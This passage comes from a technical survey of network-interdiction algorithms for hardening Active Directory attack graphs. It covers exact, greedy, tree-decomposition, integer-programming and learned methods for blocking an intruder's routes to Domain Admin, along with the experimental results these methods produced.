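- leave the route open, record its success rate, and set this entry node aside.

It repeats this with the remaining budget and entry nodes until either runs out, and keeps the plan with the lowest average.

This always finds the best plan. If the best plan blocks an edge of the route, some branch blocks that edge too. If the best plan blocks none of the route's edges, the route is still that entry node's shortest, so the recorded success rate is final. In the example with G, the algorithm might start with an entry node's route through C1. One branch blocks G→C1. The same entry node then has a route through C2, and blocking G→C2 cuts off all three entry nodes. The greedy method never finds this plan because the first block has no immediate benefit.

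If l is the greatest number of hops on a route, the number of combinations is at most

l^b × C(b + s − 1, b),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The factor lᵇ counts the choices of edge, and the other factor counts the orders in which b blocks and up to s − 1 decisions to set an entry node aside can follow each other. With ten blocks and five entry nodes there are 1,001 such orders. If a typical route has two blockable edges, the total comes to about a million combinations. With 20 blocks and ten entry nodes it is about ten trillion.

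### Working outwards from the target

The second algorithm requires a graph without cycles but allows any number of entry nodes. Without cycles, the algorithm can process the nodes in order, starting from the target, so that every edge leads from a later node to an earlier one. A node's distance to the target then depends only on the distances of the nodes its edges lead to and on which of those edges the defender blocks. As with separate budgets at every node, the defender should block the edges at a node that give the shortest routes, so the only remaining choice is how many to block there.

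In the example with G, C1 and C2 are both one hop from the target, and the defender has two blocks to divide between G and the three entry nodes behind it:

| Blocks spent at G | Blocks left for the entry nodes | G's distance to the target | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.286 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.572 |
| 2 | 0 | infinite | 0 |

A large graph has too many possible divisions of the budget among its nodes for the program to try them all, so it uses a tree decomposition, which arranges small overlapping groups of nodes in a tree. Each group introduces one new node and includes every node that the new node's edges lead to, which is all the program needs to compute the new node's distance. For each combination of distances within a group and each remaining budget, the program tries every number of blocks for the new node, then every division of the rest of the budget between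 the branches further out. It stores each answer so that it only has to compute it once.

A distance can take l + 2 values, from 0 to l hops or infinite. With n nodes and a treewidth of w, the running time is proportional to

(l + 2)^(w+1) × b² × n.

For routes of up to eight hops and a treewidth of 3, the first factor is 10,000. The program stores one distance per node, whereas Dvořák and Knop's method needs one for every pair of nodes in a group.

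Real account networks usually contain cycles. Guo and colleagues worked with networks from DBCreator, the BloodHound team's generator of artificial Active Directory data, and removing a few nodes was always enough to eliminate the cycles. They argue that administrators could make similar changes to a real network.

### Guessing the attacker's choices

On a tree the attacker has no decisions to make. In a graph that is nearly a tree, the only decisions come at splitting nodes, which have more than one outgoing edge. An artificial network with 500 computers had just 12 of them among the nodes that could reach the target, with at most three outgoing edges each. At each one, the attacker either takes one of up to three routes or finds them all closed, so there are at most 4¹², or about 17 million, combinations of choices. The third algorithm goes through the attacker's choices instead of the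 defender's plans:

1. Guess which route the attacker takes at every splitting node when facing the best plan, or that no route is open there.
2. Follow the guessed routes to find each splitting node's distance to the target, and make their edges unblockable, since the guess requires them to stay open.
3. Look at each route not taken. If it would be shorter than the guessed one, the defender must block it, at the blockable edge nearest the target. If it has no blockable edge, or the budget runs out, discard the guess.
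4. The attacker now has only one sensible route from every node, as on a tree. Spend the remaining budget greedily.

Trying every guess finds the best plan, because one of them must match the attacker's reply to that plan. There are three guesses in the example with G. If the guess is that the attacker goes through C1, G→C1 must stay open, and the greedy step can cut off only two entry nodes. Guessing C2 gives the same result. If the guess is that the attacker finds no open route at G, the defender has to block both G→C1 and G→C2, which cuts off every entry node.

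The number of guesses is at most 3^h, where h is the number of edges beyond those of a tree. When h is too large, Guo and colleagues use a neural network to predict the attacker's choice at each splitting node from features such as the node's distance to the target and the number of entry nodes behind it. During training, they change some of the predicted choices at random, compute the resulting plan and success rate, and adjust the network towards the choices that were worst for the attacker. They use no data on real attackers. The method is not guaranteed to find the best plan.

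### Tests on a network of 5,997 nodes

Guo and colleagues tested the methods on a DBCreator network with 2,000 computers, 5,997 nodes and 18,795 edges. They randomly chose about a fifth of the edges to be blockable, drew the entry nodes at random and ran ten trials for each setting. The figures below are the attacker's average success rates, so lower is better for the defender. For the rows marked acyclic, they removed four nodes to break the cycles.

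| Setting | Blocks | Entry nodes | Exact | Neural network | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 10 | 5 | 0.308 | 0.324 | 0.483 |
| Acyclic | 10 | 5 | 0.449 | 0.449 | 0.449 |
| Acyclic, extra substitute edges | 10 | 5 | 0.465 | 0.465 | 0.566 |
| Original network | 20 | 10 | – | 0.450 | 0.438 |
| Original network, 40% of edges blockable | 20 | 10 | – | 0.226 | 0.287 |

On the original network with ten blocks, the exact method that branches on shortest paths took 5.5 seconds per trial. The greedy method took about a tenth of a second but found the best plan in only one trial out of ten. The neural network found it in nine out of ten but took 34 seconds, so the exact method was both better and faster than the neural network here.

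The average is as low as 0.308 mainly because blocking cuts off entry nodes. If all five still had a route, each route would need to be about 23 hops long to give that average.

Without cycles, the greedy method matched the optimum in all ten trials, as it should on a graph so close to a tree. The tree-decomposition program took seven thousandths of a second, less than the greedy method itself. Guo and colleagues then added substitutes on purpose, by duplicating the far ends of blockable edges so that closing one way through left another open. The greedy method now missed the best plan in four trials out of ten. (The attacker does better in the acyclic network than in the original one. Removing nodes can only close routes, so the random draws of entry nodes and blockable edges probably differed, and the rows are best read one at a time.)

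With 20 blocks and ten entry nodes, the branching method was too slow and the cycles ruled out the tree-decomposition program, so there is no exact result for comparison. The greedy method beat the neural network in three trials, lost in one and tied in six. Guo and colleagues explain that with so much budget and so few blockable edges, the greedy method runs out of better edges to block and ends up blocking the substitutes as well. When they made 40% of the edges blockable, the greedy method had other edges to block, and it lost in five trials and tied in the other five.

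All these networks are artificial, because an organisation's real attack graph is too sensitive to publish. In the 5,997-node network, only 339 nodes (about 6%) could reach Domain Admin, whereas 70% of users in the surveyed organisations had a route into Tier 0. The artificial network has three edges per node, compared with about 13 in the organisation that Dunagan and colleagues studied. Extra edges mean more splitting nodes and more substitutes. They make the greedy method less reliable, and each one can triple the work of an algorithm that guesses the attacker's choices.

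## 2022 to 2024: an attacker who chooses where to enter

In their 2022 model, Guo and colleagues replaced the random entry node with an attacker who picks the best one, for example an intruder who has captured several accounts. The defender therefore minimises the worst-case success rate instead of the average one. Edges also have their own failure rates. In the tests, a HasSession edge fails 20% of the time, because it depends on a login session, while AdminTo and MemberOf edges fail 5% of the time.

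With fixed blocks, this is the k most vital arcs problem, which is NP-hard in general. Guo and colleagues therefore looked for features of account networks that make it easier to solve.

### Short routes are not enough

One such feature might be that attack routes are short. BloodHound's developers speak of "six degrees of domain admin", after the idea that a chain of about six acquaintances links any two people. Guo and colleagues treat this as an unproven observation, and they show that short routes alone would not make the problem easy. For fixed blocks, Baier and others proved in 2006 that finding the fewest blocks that close every route of up to four hops is NP-hard.

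For mixed blocking, Guo and colleagues start from the vertex cover problem on a railway map. Each town becomes a path from the entry node to the target with three blockable edges in a row, called left, middle and right. The left and right edges each have an unblockable detour containing a weak edge, which attackers almost never get across. Each railway line between two towns becomes two more weak edges, one from the end of each town's left edge to the start of the other town's right edge. No route has more than seven hops.

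The defender wants every route to cross at least two weak edges. In each town, this takes either one block, on the middle edge, or two blocks, on the left and right edges. If two joined towns both have only the middle block, the attacker can take one town's left edge, the line and the other town's right edge, crossing only one weak edge. So at least one end of every line needs two blocks, and the smallest sufficient budget is the number of towns plus the size of the smallest cover.

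Random blocking hardly reduces this budget. With 100 towns, a weak edge has a success rate of 10⁻⁸, and the defender must keep the attacker's success rate to at most 10⁻¹⁶, so a block that is absent once in ten thousand days is too unreliable to count. Randomising therefore saves at most a ten-thousandth of the budget, or 0.02 of a block, and rounding the budget up to a whole number gives the size of the smallest cover.

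### Paths with only one way onward

It does help that most nodes have only one useful outgoing edge. An account with two separate ways to gain privileges usually reflects a security exception or a mistake. Guo and colleagues define a non-splitting path as one that leaves an entry node or a splitting node and continues to the next splitting node or the target. Every node in between has only one way onward.

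The defender never needs more than one block on such a path, and it should go on the last blockable edge. An attacker who crosses any earlier edge of the path has to cross that one too, so moving a block there never opens a route. It may close more routes, because other paths can join partway along. The same holds for mixed blocking. If the defender blocks two edges of a path with probabilities x and y, the product formula gives the attacker a chance of

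(1 − x)(1 − y) = 1 − x − y + xy

of finding both open. Putting the whole x + y on the last blockable edge removes the term xy.

A network then shrinks to its entry nodes, splitting nodes and target, with one edge for each non-splitting path. The new edge's success rate is the product of the old ones. In the small network with entry nodes E1 and E2, only E1 splits, and the three non-splitting paths are the three routes. The last blockable edge is M→T on one of them and N→T on the other two, so the defender only has to consider two edges out of five. With x(e) equal to 1 for a block and 0 otherwise, and r(v) for the attacker's best success rate from node v, the defender's problem becomes

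minimise r*

subject to

- r* ≥ r(E1) and r* ≥ r(E2),
- r(E1) ≥ 0.72 − x(M→T),
- r(E1) ≥ 0.56 − x(N→T),
- r(E2) ≥ 0.63 − x(N→T),
- x(M→T) + x(N→T) ≤ b.

In general, a path from u to v with success rate c and last blockable edge e gives the constraint r(u) ≥ c·r(v) − x(e). Blocking e makes the right-hand side zero or negative, so the constraint no longer matters. A path without blockable edges has the same constraint without x(e). Two paths with the same last blockable edge share the unknown x(e), so one block closes both, as with the two paths through N→T here.

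The subtraction is exact for whole blocks but very loose for fractional ones. With b = 1, the relaxation of this program gives an attacker success rate of 0.175, while the best fixed plan leaves 0.63. Multiplying x(e) by the unblocked value of c·r(v), as Pan and Morton did for smugglers, would raise the bound to 0.336. Guo and colleagues could use the loose version because the program has few unknowns. Their earlier network of 500 computers had 12 splitting nodes with at most three outgoing edges each, so with 20 entry nodes it would have at most 56 non-splitting paths.

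Before solving, they shrink the network further by deleting every node that cannot reach the target. They also delete edges into entry nodes, since an attacker who passes through an entry node could have started there. If two non-splitting paths join the same two nodes, and the one with the higher success rate has no blockable edge, they delete the other because the attacker will never use it.

### A tree-decomposition program for networks with cycles

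Guo and colleagues' 2021 program for tree-like networks required a graph without cycles. The new program handles only fixed blocks, but it allows cycles because it stores more information about each group of nodes. It starts from a network with no edges and works through the groups of a tree decomposition. Once it has processed all of a node's neighbours, it chooses which of the remaining edges at that node to put back and which to block. It then discards the node and keeps only the distances between the nodes still in the group, their distances from the nearest entry node, and the number of blocks used.

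In the small network, the program can deal with E2 and E1 before the others. Afterwards, it needs to know only how well an attacker can reach M and N. With up to two blocks, five cases remain:

| Blocks used | Best success rate to M | Best success rate to N |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 1 | unreachable | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | unreachable |
| 2 | unreachable | 0.8 |

The program drops the plan that blocks only E1→N because it leaves the same success rates as blocking nothing. After the program has also processed M and N, its final list shows an attacker success rate of 0.72 with no blocks, 0.63 with one and 0 with two.

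In a network with cycles, a route can leave a group of nodes, pass through a part of the network that the program has already finished, and come back through another node. This is why the program stores a distance for every pair of nodes. With H possible success rates for a route, a treewidth of w, n nodes and b blocks, its worst-case running time is proportional to

H^(2w²) × b² × w² × n.

The tree program is still faster than the integer program on some networks. If an entry node leads to the target by thousands of separate two-hop routes, the treewidth is only 2, so the tree program stays fast. But every route is a non-splitting path, so the integer program grows with the network.

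### Learning which edges to block

When the list of cases gets too long, Guo and colleagues replace the exhaustive search with reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves its choices by trial and error. The network visits the blockable edges in the order set by the tree decomposition and decides whether to block each one. Its input is the current group's distances, the budget spent and the number of decisions made. The method carries only one case from group to group. After the last decision, the network receives a reward that depends on the attacker's success rate.

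Large networks require too many decisions in a row, so Guo and colleagues pick a limited number of edges and treat the rest as unblockable. They first pick the blockable edges of a minimum cut, then add the blockable edges closest to the target if they haven't reached the limit.

In the test setting that took the least computation to solve, the learner found the best plan in all ten draws after an hour of training. In the setting that took the most, it found the best plan in nine of ten draws after four hours, with an average success rate of 0.319 compared with the optimum of 0.315. The integer program solved the same cases in a tenth of a second or less, so the learner is mainly of interest for networks with many splitting nodes.

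Guo and colleagues also checked that the neural network was using the distances. On a test network where it had to pick the right 20 of 40 edges, they replaced the distances with zeros or random numbers. After 50 rounds of training, the attacker's success rate was 0.117 with the real distances, 0.371 with zeros and 0.415 with random numbers. Even with the real distances, the result was some way from the optimal rate of 0.024.

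### Blocking at random within a budget

In an example from Guo and colleagues, three entry nodes share a last edge that the defender cannot block. Two fixed blocks leave the attacker a success rate of 0.76. The best mixed plan blocks the three routes with probabilities 0.691, 0.675 and 0.634, which lowers the attacker's success rate to 0.279 on every route. The defender can carry out this plan by leaving exactly one route open each day, chosen at random with probabilities 0.309, 0.325 and 0.366.

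For larger networks, Guo and colleagues switch to logarithms. Blocking an edge with probability B adds the length a = −ln(1 − B), and the attacker takes the shortest route. This is almost Fulkerson and Harding's problem of dividing a budget of delay, a linear program. The difference is the budget constraint, which becomes

sum of (1 − e^(−a)) over all edges ≤ b.

The more length an edge already has, the less of the budget extra length uses. The first 0.693 uses half a block and the next 0.693 only a quarter, so the average of two plans within budget can exceed it. With a budget of one block, for example, one plan could block edge A with probability 0.99 and another could block edge B with probability 0.99. Averaging their lengths gives a blocking probability of 0.9 on each edge, which uses 1.8 blocks. Linear programming requires the average of any two allowed plans to be allowed too.

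An edge blocked with certainty would also need infinite length, so Guo and colleagues cap every blocking probability at 0.99. If the best plan leaves the attacker at least a 1% chance of success, the cap does not make the defender worse off, because blocking an edge with probability 0.99 cuts the attacker's chance on every route through it to 1% or less. If the computed plan leaves the attacker less than a 1% chance, it is nearly optimal.

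They then have two ways to handle the budget constraint. The first limits the total added length instead, which makes the problem linear. It solves this linear problem, computes how many blocks the plan uses, and raises or lowers the limit until the plan fits the budget. This method ignores the discount for concentrating length on a few edges, so it may miss the best plan.

The other way is to cut the range from 0 to 0.99 into ten intervals and replace the logarithm with a straight line on each. This makes the program mixed-integer, because it has to choose an interval for each edge. Lines below the curve understate the added length, so they give a plan within the defender's budget and overstate the attacker's success rate. Lines above the curve give a value that no mixed plan can beat under the product formula. If the two values are close, the plan is close to optimal.

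### Independent and coordinated draws

The formula behind these programs multiplies together the probabilities that each edge on a route is open. This is correct if the defender blocks each edge independently. But Guo and colleagues define a mixed plan as a random choice among sets of b edges, so whether one edge is blocked usually depends on which others are.

Take a route with two edges, each of which the defender blocks half the time:

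| How the defender draws | Chance that both edges are open |
|---|---|
| Blocks both edges on the same days | 1/2 |
| Tosses a separate coin for each edge | 1/4 |
| Blocks exactly one edge every day | 0 |

The defender uses an average of one block a day in each case. With a strict budget of one block a day, only the last method is possible, and the attacker never gets through. The formula gives 1/4.

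The chance that a draw hits a route is at most the sum of the blocking probabilities of the route's edges, as Dahan, Amin and Jaillet (2018) note in *Probability Distributions on Partially Ordered Sets and Network Interdiction Games*. It equals the sum only if no draw blocks two edges of the route. Their main theorem shows that, in a network without cycles, a single way of drawing can achieve this on every route at once, provided that no route's probabilities add up to more than 1. However, they don't limit how many edges the defender blocks at the same time, so the draws may need more than b blocks on some days and fewer on others.

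A defender with exactly b blocks every day can use dependent rounding, a procedure that turns probabilities into yes-or-no choices. *Proportional Approval Voting, Harmonic k-median, and Negative Association* (2017) lists its properties, which Aravind Srinivasan had proved. Every edge keeps its blocking probability, the number of blocks stays fixed, and the chance that all the edges in any group are open is at most the product of their separate chances. So if the defender chooses blocks this way, the attacker's success rates are at most those that Guo and colleagues compute.

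The formula can still lead to the wrong probabilities. Suppose two roads lead into a junction and two lead out to the target, and each pair has a good road (success rate 0.9) and a poor one (0.6). The defender can block one road a day. The best plan under the product formula blocks the good road in with probability 0.333, the good road out with 0.467 and the poor road out with 0.2, which leaves the attacker a success rate of 0.288. Blocking each good road with probability 3/8 and each poor road with 1/8 lowers that to 0.27, because only one road is ever closed and so the chance that a route is blocked is the sum of its roads' blocking probabilities. No plan can get below 0.27, because the attacker can choose at random between good-then-poor and poor-then-good. These two routes share no road, so one block stops at most one of them.

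The gap is small here, and the formula is exact whenever each route has at most one edge that the defender ever blocks, as in the example with three entry nodes.

### Results on three artificial networks

Guo and colleagues tested the methods on two networks from DBCreator and one from ADSimulator, another open-source generator. The ADSimulator network has the fewest nodes but is the least like a tree. They drew 20 entry nodes at random from the 40 nodes furthest from the target. Edges further from the target were more likely to be blockable, because they mostly concern individual employees' access rather than links between servers and administrators. The figures are the attacker's worst-case success rates, averaged over ten random draws. The mixed plans come from the program that uses straight lines below the curve, and the last column gives the bound from the lines above the curve.

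| Nodes | Budget | Greedy | Best fixed plan | Mixed plan | Bound for mixed plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,997 | 5 | 0.521 | 0.480 | 0.335 | 0.333 |
| 5,997 | 10 | 0.499 | 0.263 | 0.270 | 0.263 |
| 12,001 | 5 | 0.376 | 0.373 | 0.179 | 0.176 |
| 12,001 | 10 | 0.376 | 0.117 | 0.023 | 0.014 |
| 3,015 | 5 | 0.448 | 0.409 | 0.303 | 0.297 |
| 3,015 | 10 | 0.448 | 0.315 | 0.191 | 0.183 |

The integer program found the best fixed plan in a tenth of a second or less in every setting. Greedy blocking was slower, taking nine seconds on the ADSimulator network with ten blocks. The tree-decomposition program took less than 0.2 seconds on the 5,997-node network but over four hours on the 12,001-node network with five blocks, and it could not handle the other three settings.

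Doubling the budget did not improve the greedy method's result on two of the three networks, because many routes tie. Edges have only two failure rates, so any two routes with the same number of session edges and the same number of other edges have the same success rate. All the entry nodes are also far from the target, so many routes have similar lengths. A route with three session edges and six others succeeds with probability 0.8³ × 0.95⁶ = 0.376, which equals the greedy result on the 12,001-node network. The greedy method probably left such a route open in all ten draws.

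If seven routes tie for best and share no blockable edge, the first six blocks do not lower the worst-case success rate. The greedy method ranks edges by the immediate gain from blocking them, and here every edge has a gain of zero, so the method can spend the whole budget on edges that are on none of the seven routes. Averaging over random entry nodes partly avoids this problem, because cutting off one entry node lowers the average even if the others keep their routes.

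The exact program also barely lowered the attacker's success rate with five blocks on that network, leaving it at 0.373. This suggests that closing all the tied routes nearly always took more than five blocks. With ten blocks, the program could often close them all, and the success rate fell to 0.117.

Every block helps under mixed blocking, because the defender can spread a few blocks over many routes that are equally good for the attacker. If ten separate routes each had a success rate of 0.376, hiding five blocks among them, with each route equally likely to be blocked, would cut the attacker's success rate to 0.188 on each, close to the measured 0.179.

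On the 5,997-node network with ten blocks, however, the mixed plan is slightly worse than the best fixed plan (0.270 against 0.263), even though a fixed plan is a mixed plan with probabilities of 0 and 1. There are probably two reasons. The cap prevents a mixed plan from closing a route completely with a single block, and the straight line understates the length of a heavily blocked edge. When an edge's blocking probability is 0.99, the program uses 0.024 instead of 0.01 as its chance of being open. Both matter most in draws where ten fixed blocks can cut off every entry node.

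Given the bound of 0.263, randomising could gain almost nothing in this setting. If the best fixed plan leaves the attacker some chance of success, and every route offering that chance contains a blockable edge, the defender can do better by moving a little probability from the fixed blocks to edges on those routes. So in nearly all of the ten draws, either the fixed plan cut off every entry node or one of the attacker's best routes had no blockable edge.

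### Growing a list of attack routes

Zhang, Ward and colleagues (2023), in *A Scalable Double Oracle Algorithm for Hardening Large Active Directory Systems*, looked only for fixed plans, because an intruder's scan would reveal which links exist. Their networks were much larger than those of Guo and colleagues and included all of BloodHound's edge types.

Their method closely resembles Israeli and Wood's covering algorithm. It lists the attacker's best reply to each plan, and an integer program looks for at most b edges that hit every listed route. The methods differ mainly when a new reply is shorter than some listed routes. Israeli and Wood keep the longer routes and record the best plan, so they never have to find the same route twice. Zhang and colleagues delete the longer routes, although they may need them again.

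The search ends when a plan is a cut or when no set of b edges hits every listed route. In the second case, every plan within the budget misses some listed route, and no listed route is longer than the last one added, so the length of that last route is the best the defender can achieve.

Most of the speed comes from keeping the integer program small. It contains only the edges that at least two listed routes share, plus one edge from each listed route that has no shared edge, since all the edges on such a route are equally useful. On networks of almost 100,000 nodes, the method finished within seconds, while Guo and colleagues' integer programs took over an hour. It also ran quickly on part of a real university network with 55,949 nodes and 625,835 edges, where removing a few edges was enough to cut off the target.

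The number of entry nodes and the size of the network had little effect on the running time, but the budget had a large effect. The time can grow exponentially with the number of blocks, and on some networks the method reached its one-hour limit.

Zhang and colleagues compared the optimal plans with the "weakest links" reported by GoodHound, an open-source tool built on BloodHound. GoodHound finds one shortest route in hops from each security group to the valuable accounts, and ranks edges by how many of these routes they appear on. Removing the same number of top-ranked edges as the optimal plan rarely closed all of the attacker's best routes and sometimes closed none. Closing them all by working down the ranking could take thousands of removals, while fewer than 20 well-chosen ones were enough. GoodHound counts only one route per group even if many tie, and it measures routes in hops, although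 the routes most likely to succeed did not always have the fewest hops.

The comparison favours the new method because Zhang and colleagues judged both methods by the attacker's best routes, while GoodHound is designed to reduce the number of exposed users.

### Counting the accounts that can reach the target

Once the attacker has a best route with no blockable edge, the defender can no longer improve the worst-case objective, even though any remaining budget could still cut off other accounts. Zhang, Ward and Nguyen (2024), in *Practical Anytime Algorithms for Judicious Partitioning of Active Directory Attack Graphs*, therefore maximise the number of accounts and computers with no route left to the target. This is Guo and colleagues' 2021 objective with every open route counted equally, whatever its length, and it is also NP-hard.

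The two objectives can call for different blocks even in the small network. With one block, a defender using the worst-case objective would block M→T or E1→M, which lowers the attacker's best chance to 0.63 but cuts off neither entry node. A defender counting accounts would block N→T or E2→N, which cuts off E2 but leaves the attacker's best chance at 0.72.

Zhang and colleagues' spiral algorithm runs integer programs on parts of the network instead of one on the whole network. Suppose the best plan so far cuts off x of the s accounts. Any better plan leaves at most s − x − 1 accounts with a route. So if the algorithm picks any s − x accounts and one route from each, a better plan must cut at least one of those routes. The algorithm collects the edges of such routes and runs an integer program in which only these edges can be blocked. If the program finds a better plan, the algorithm starts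 a new collection. If not, it looks for routes with edges it hasn't used yet and adds those. An administrator can stop it at any time and use the best plan so far, but proving that a plan is optimal may require adding every edge in the network.

On a network with 347,370 edges and a budget of five blocks, the spiral algorithm took 69 seconds to reach the optimum, and the full integer program took 1,099 seconds. With a budget of ten blocks or more on that network, the full program did not finish within an hour. On the smallest network, with a budget of five blocks, the full program was faster, taking 2 seconds while the spiral algorithm took 18.

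Zhang and colleagues then gave the spiral algorithm 60 seconds and compared its plans with those of their 2023 method, which lengthens the attacker's best route. The table shows how many accounts and computers each method cut off:

| Accounts and computers | Budget | Lengthening the best route | Spiral algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 505 | 5 | 9 | 37 |
| 505 | 10 | 18 | 52 |
| 1,091 | 5 | 2 | 37 |
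| 1,091 | 10 | 9 | 52 |
| 2,061 | 5 | 14 | 42 |
| 2,061 | 10 | 21 | 58 |
| 4,868 | 5 | 2 | 38 |
| 4,868 | 10 | 6 | 54 |

The spiral algorithm cut off three to nineteen times as many accounts and computers from the target as the other method, as expected, because the other method pursues a different goal. Zhang and colleagues did not report how much the spiral plans lowered the attacker's best success rate. Even with ten well-chosen blocks, 4,814 of the 4,868 accounts and computers in the largest network, or 99%, still had a route to the target.

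## 2022 to 2026: attackers who retry, err or cannot see the blocks

Nearly all the models so far assume that the attacker makes one attempt along one route and knows the network and the blocks exactly. They also assume that the network does not change and that the defender knows from the start which edges the organisation can do without. Since 2022, researchers have dropped these assumptions one at a time.

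### An attacker who can try again

An intruder who fails to crack one password can try another. Goel, Neumann and colleagues (2023) therefore give every attempt on an edge three possible outcomes in *Defending Active Directory by Combining Neural Network Based Dynamic Program and Evolutionary Diversity Optimisation*. The attacker may succeed and gain the node at the far end, fail and lose that edge but carry on, or be detected, which ends the attack. The attacker keeps every node gained and can make the next attempt from any of them or from any entry node. A block raises an edge's failure rate to 100%, and the attacker sees the blocks, as before.

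The basic game is the special case in which every failed attempt is detected. The table shows the attacker's best chance in the small network when some or all failed attempts go undetected. The edges have the same success rates in every row.

| Unsuccessful attempts | No blocks | M→T blocked | N→T blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always lead to detection | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Lead to detection half the time | 0.812 | 0.658 | 0.72 |
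| Always go unnoticed | 0.912 | 0.686 | 0.72 |

In the last row, the attacker loses nothing by failing, so it tries every route. The way through M works with probability 0.72. The attacker reaches N unless both edges into it fail, so the way through N works with probability 0.98 × 0.7 = 0.686. Both ways fail with probability 0.28 × 0.314 = 0.088. Blocking N→T, which didn't help the defender in the basic game, now removes the attacker's fallback.

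The shortest path can even give the wrong first step. Suppose two edges lead straight to the target. One succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise gives the attacker away, while the other succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise fails unnoticed. The shortest path is the 0.7 edge, but an attacker who tries the 0.6 edge first, then the 0.7 edge if that fails, gets through with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88. The attacker's best response is now a policy, a rule for what to try next after every combination of successes and failures.

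### Why the best policy is hard to compute

In the basic game, one run of Dijkstra's algorithm finds the attacker's best response. With retries, finding it is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp-P-hard"), which means that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in the class #P. Problems in #P ask how many solutions there are, such as how many sets of k towns touch every line on a railway map. The class NP covers the simpler question of whether any such set exists. Counting can be very hard even when finding one solution is easy.

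*Enhancing Network Resilience through Machine Learning-powered Graph Combinatorial Optimization* (Goel, 2023) starts with a case in which the attacker is never detected and each edge works with probability ½. The attacker tries every edge and gets through if the working edges contain a route. The small network has five edges, so there are 2⁵ = 32 equally likely combinations of working edges. Of these, 17 contain a route, so the attacker's chance is 17/32. In a network of m edges, multiplying the attacker's chance by 2ᵐ gives the number of combinations that contain a route. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that computing this number is as hard as any problem in #P.

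An attacker might still play perfectly without knowing the odds. Goel rules this out with a network that offers two ways to go, each starting with an edge on which the attacker runs a 10% risk of detection. One way leads into a maze like the one above, with an unknown chance u of getting through. The other leads to a single edge with a known success rate v. The attacker's chances are

- maze first: 0.9 × (u + (1 − u) × 0.9v),
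- single edge first: 0.9 × (v + (1 − v) × 0.9u).

The difference is 0.09 × (u − v), so the attacker should enter the maze first exactly when u is greater than v. Anyone who can compute the best first move can therefore compare u with any chosen v. About m comparisons determine u exactly, because u is a multiple of 1/2ᵐ and each comparison halves the range of possible values.

The same network shows that the defender's problem is #P-hard even with a budget of one, a case that is easy in the basic game. If the defender can block either the exit from the maze or the single edge, the right choice depends on whether u is greater than v.

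### Training the attacker and the defender together

Goel and colleagues shrink the network to its non-splitting paths, the stretches with only one way onward. Each path is untried, successful or failed, so 100 paths have up to 3¹⁰⁰ states. Let V(s) be the attacker's best chance in state s. Then

V(s) = max over untried paths a of [ sum over outcomes s′ of Pr(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ],

where the attacker can only choose paths that start from a node already gained. V is 1 at the target, and 0 after detection or when no way to the target is left.

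One attempt can change the status of several paths. Suppose one path runs A→B→C→D and another E→C→D, and every edge has a 0.7 chance of success, 0.2 of failure and 0.1 of detection. An attacker who tries the path from A completes it with probability 0.343. With probability 0.34 the attempt fails before C→D, and the path from E is still available. With probability 0.098 it fails on C→D, which rules out both paths. With probability 0.219 the attacker is detected.

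Exact calculation is possible for artificial networks of 500 computers but not for much larger ones. Goel, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolutionary Defence of Active Directory Attack Graphs via GNN-Approximated Dynamic Programming*, estimate V with a graph neural network, which passes information between neighbouring nodes. Its inputs include the blocks and, for each node, the success rates of five short and mostly distinct routes to the target. The method goes like this:

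1. Generate 100 random plans, each blocking five edges.
2. Simulate attacks on these plans. Half the time the attacker makes the move with the highest estimated value, and half the time a random one. After each batch, adjust the neural network to bring its estimates closer to the right-hand side of the formula for V.
3. Evolve the plans for 10,000 steps by swapping blocked edges for unblocked ones or by mixing two plans. The neural network estimates the attacker's chance against each new plan, and the algorithm rejects plans far from the best estimate.
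4. To keep the number of plans constant, usually drop the one that adds least variety in which edges are blocked.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new plans, 100 times in all.

The plans need to vary because they are also the neural network's training data. If they were nearly alike, the network would give poor estimates for any other plan.

On the 500-computer networks, the best possible five blocks leave the attacker an average success rate of 86.32%. The plans from 2025 leave 86.40%, and those from the first version, which used an ordinary neural network, leave 86.58%. For larger networks there is no exact answer, so Goel and colleagues simulated the trained attacker against each defence. These are its average success rates:

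| Computers | Version | Evolution with variety | Evolution by score alone | Greedy blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2022 | 42.14% | 43.04% | 52.35% |
| 1,000 | 2025 | 45.82% | 45.95% | 51.19% |
| 2,000 | 2022 | 33.51% | 34.62% | 40.01% |
| 2,000 | 2025 | 37.82% | 38.68% | 43.59% |

Evolving the plans clearly beats greedy blocking, but requiring the plans to differ from one another gains less than a percentage point in the newer tests. The figures are also lower limits on the attacker's success, because a perfect attacker might do better than the trained one. The optimum for 500 computers is identical in the two papers, so the test networks were probably the same. If so, the evolved defences probably look worse in 2025 than in 2022 because the graph neural network produced a better attacker, and the older figures overstated how well the defences worked.

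The 2025 runs each took 28 to 41 hours, whereas the integer programs for the basic game solved networks of the same size in a tenth of a second. Goel also used reinforcement learning to train the attacker against several defence plans at once. This approach scaled better than the 2022 method and found better defence plans.

### An attacker who picks a worse route

In the basic game, a plan made for a perfect attacker is also safe against one who errs, but it may not be the best plan if the defender knows what kind of mistakes to expect. Mai, Bose and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Stackelberg Network Interdiction against a Boundedly Rational Adversary*, use the logit model, with which transport researchers predict how people choose routes. The probability that the attacker takes route r is

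e^(U(r)/μ) / (sum of e^(U(r′)/μ) over all routes r′),

where U(r) is the value of the route to the attacker, and μ is a number that measures how loosely the attacker's choices follow value. When μ is close to zero, the attacker nearly always takes the best route. When it is very large, all routes are about equally likely.

If U is minus the length of a route in the small network and μ is 1, the attacker chooses each route with probability proportional to its success rate, which gives 38% for E1→M→T, 33% for E2→N→T and 29% for E1→N→T. The average success rate is 0.643. Blocking M→T lowers it to 0.597, but blocking N→T raises it to 0.72, because that closes the two worse routes and the attacker always takes the best one.

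The game that Mai and colleagues study also differs from the basic one in other ways. The defender guards nodes at random, with probabilities it chooses, and each kind of guard suits only one kind of node. The attacker may pass several guarded nodes before reaching a destination. The two sides can also value each node differently, so a plan made for a perfect attacker is no longer guaranteed to be safe against one who makes mistakes. In an earlier version from 2023, Mai and colleagues proved that the defender's problem is NP-hard when the attacker makes no mistakes.

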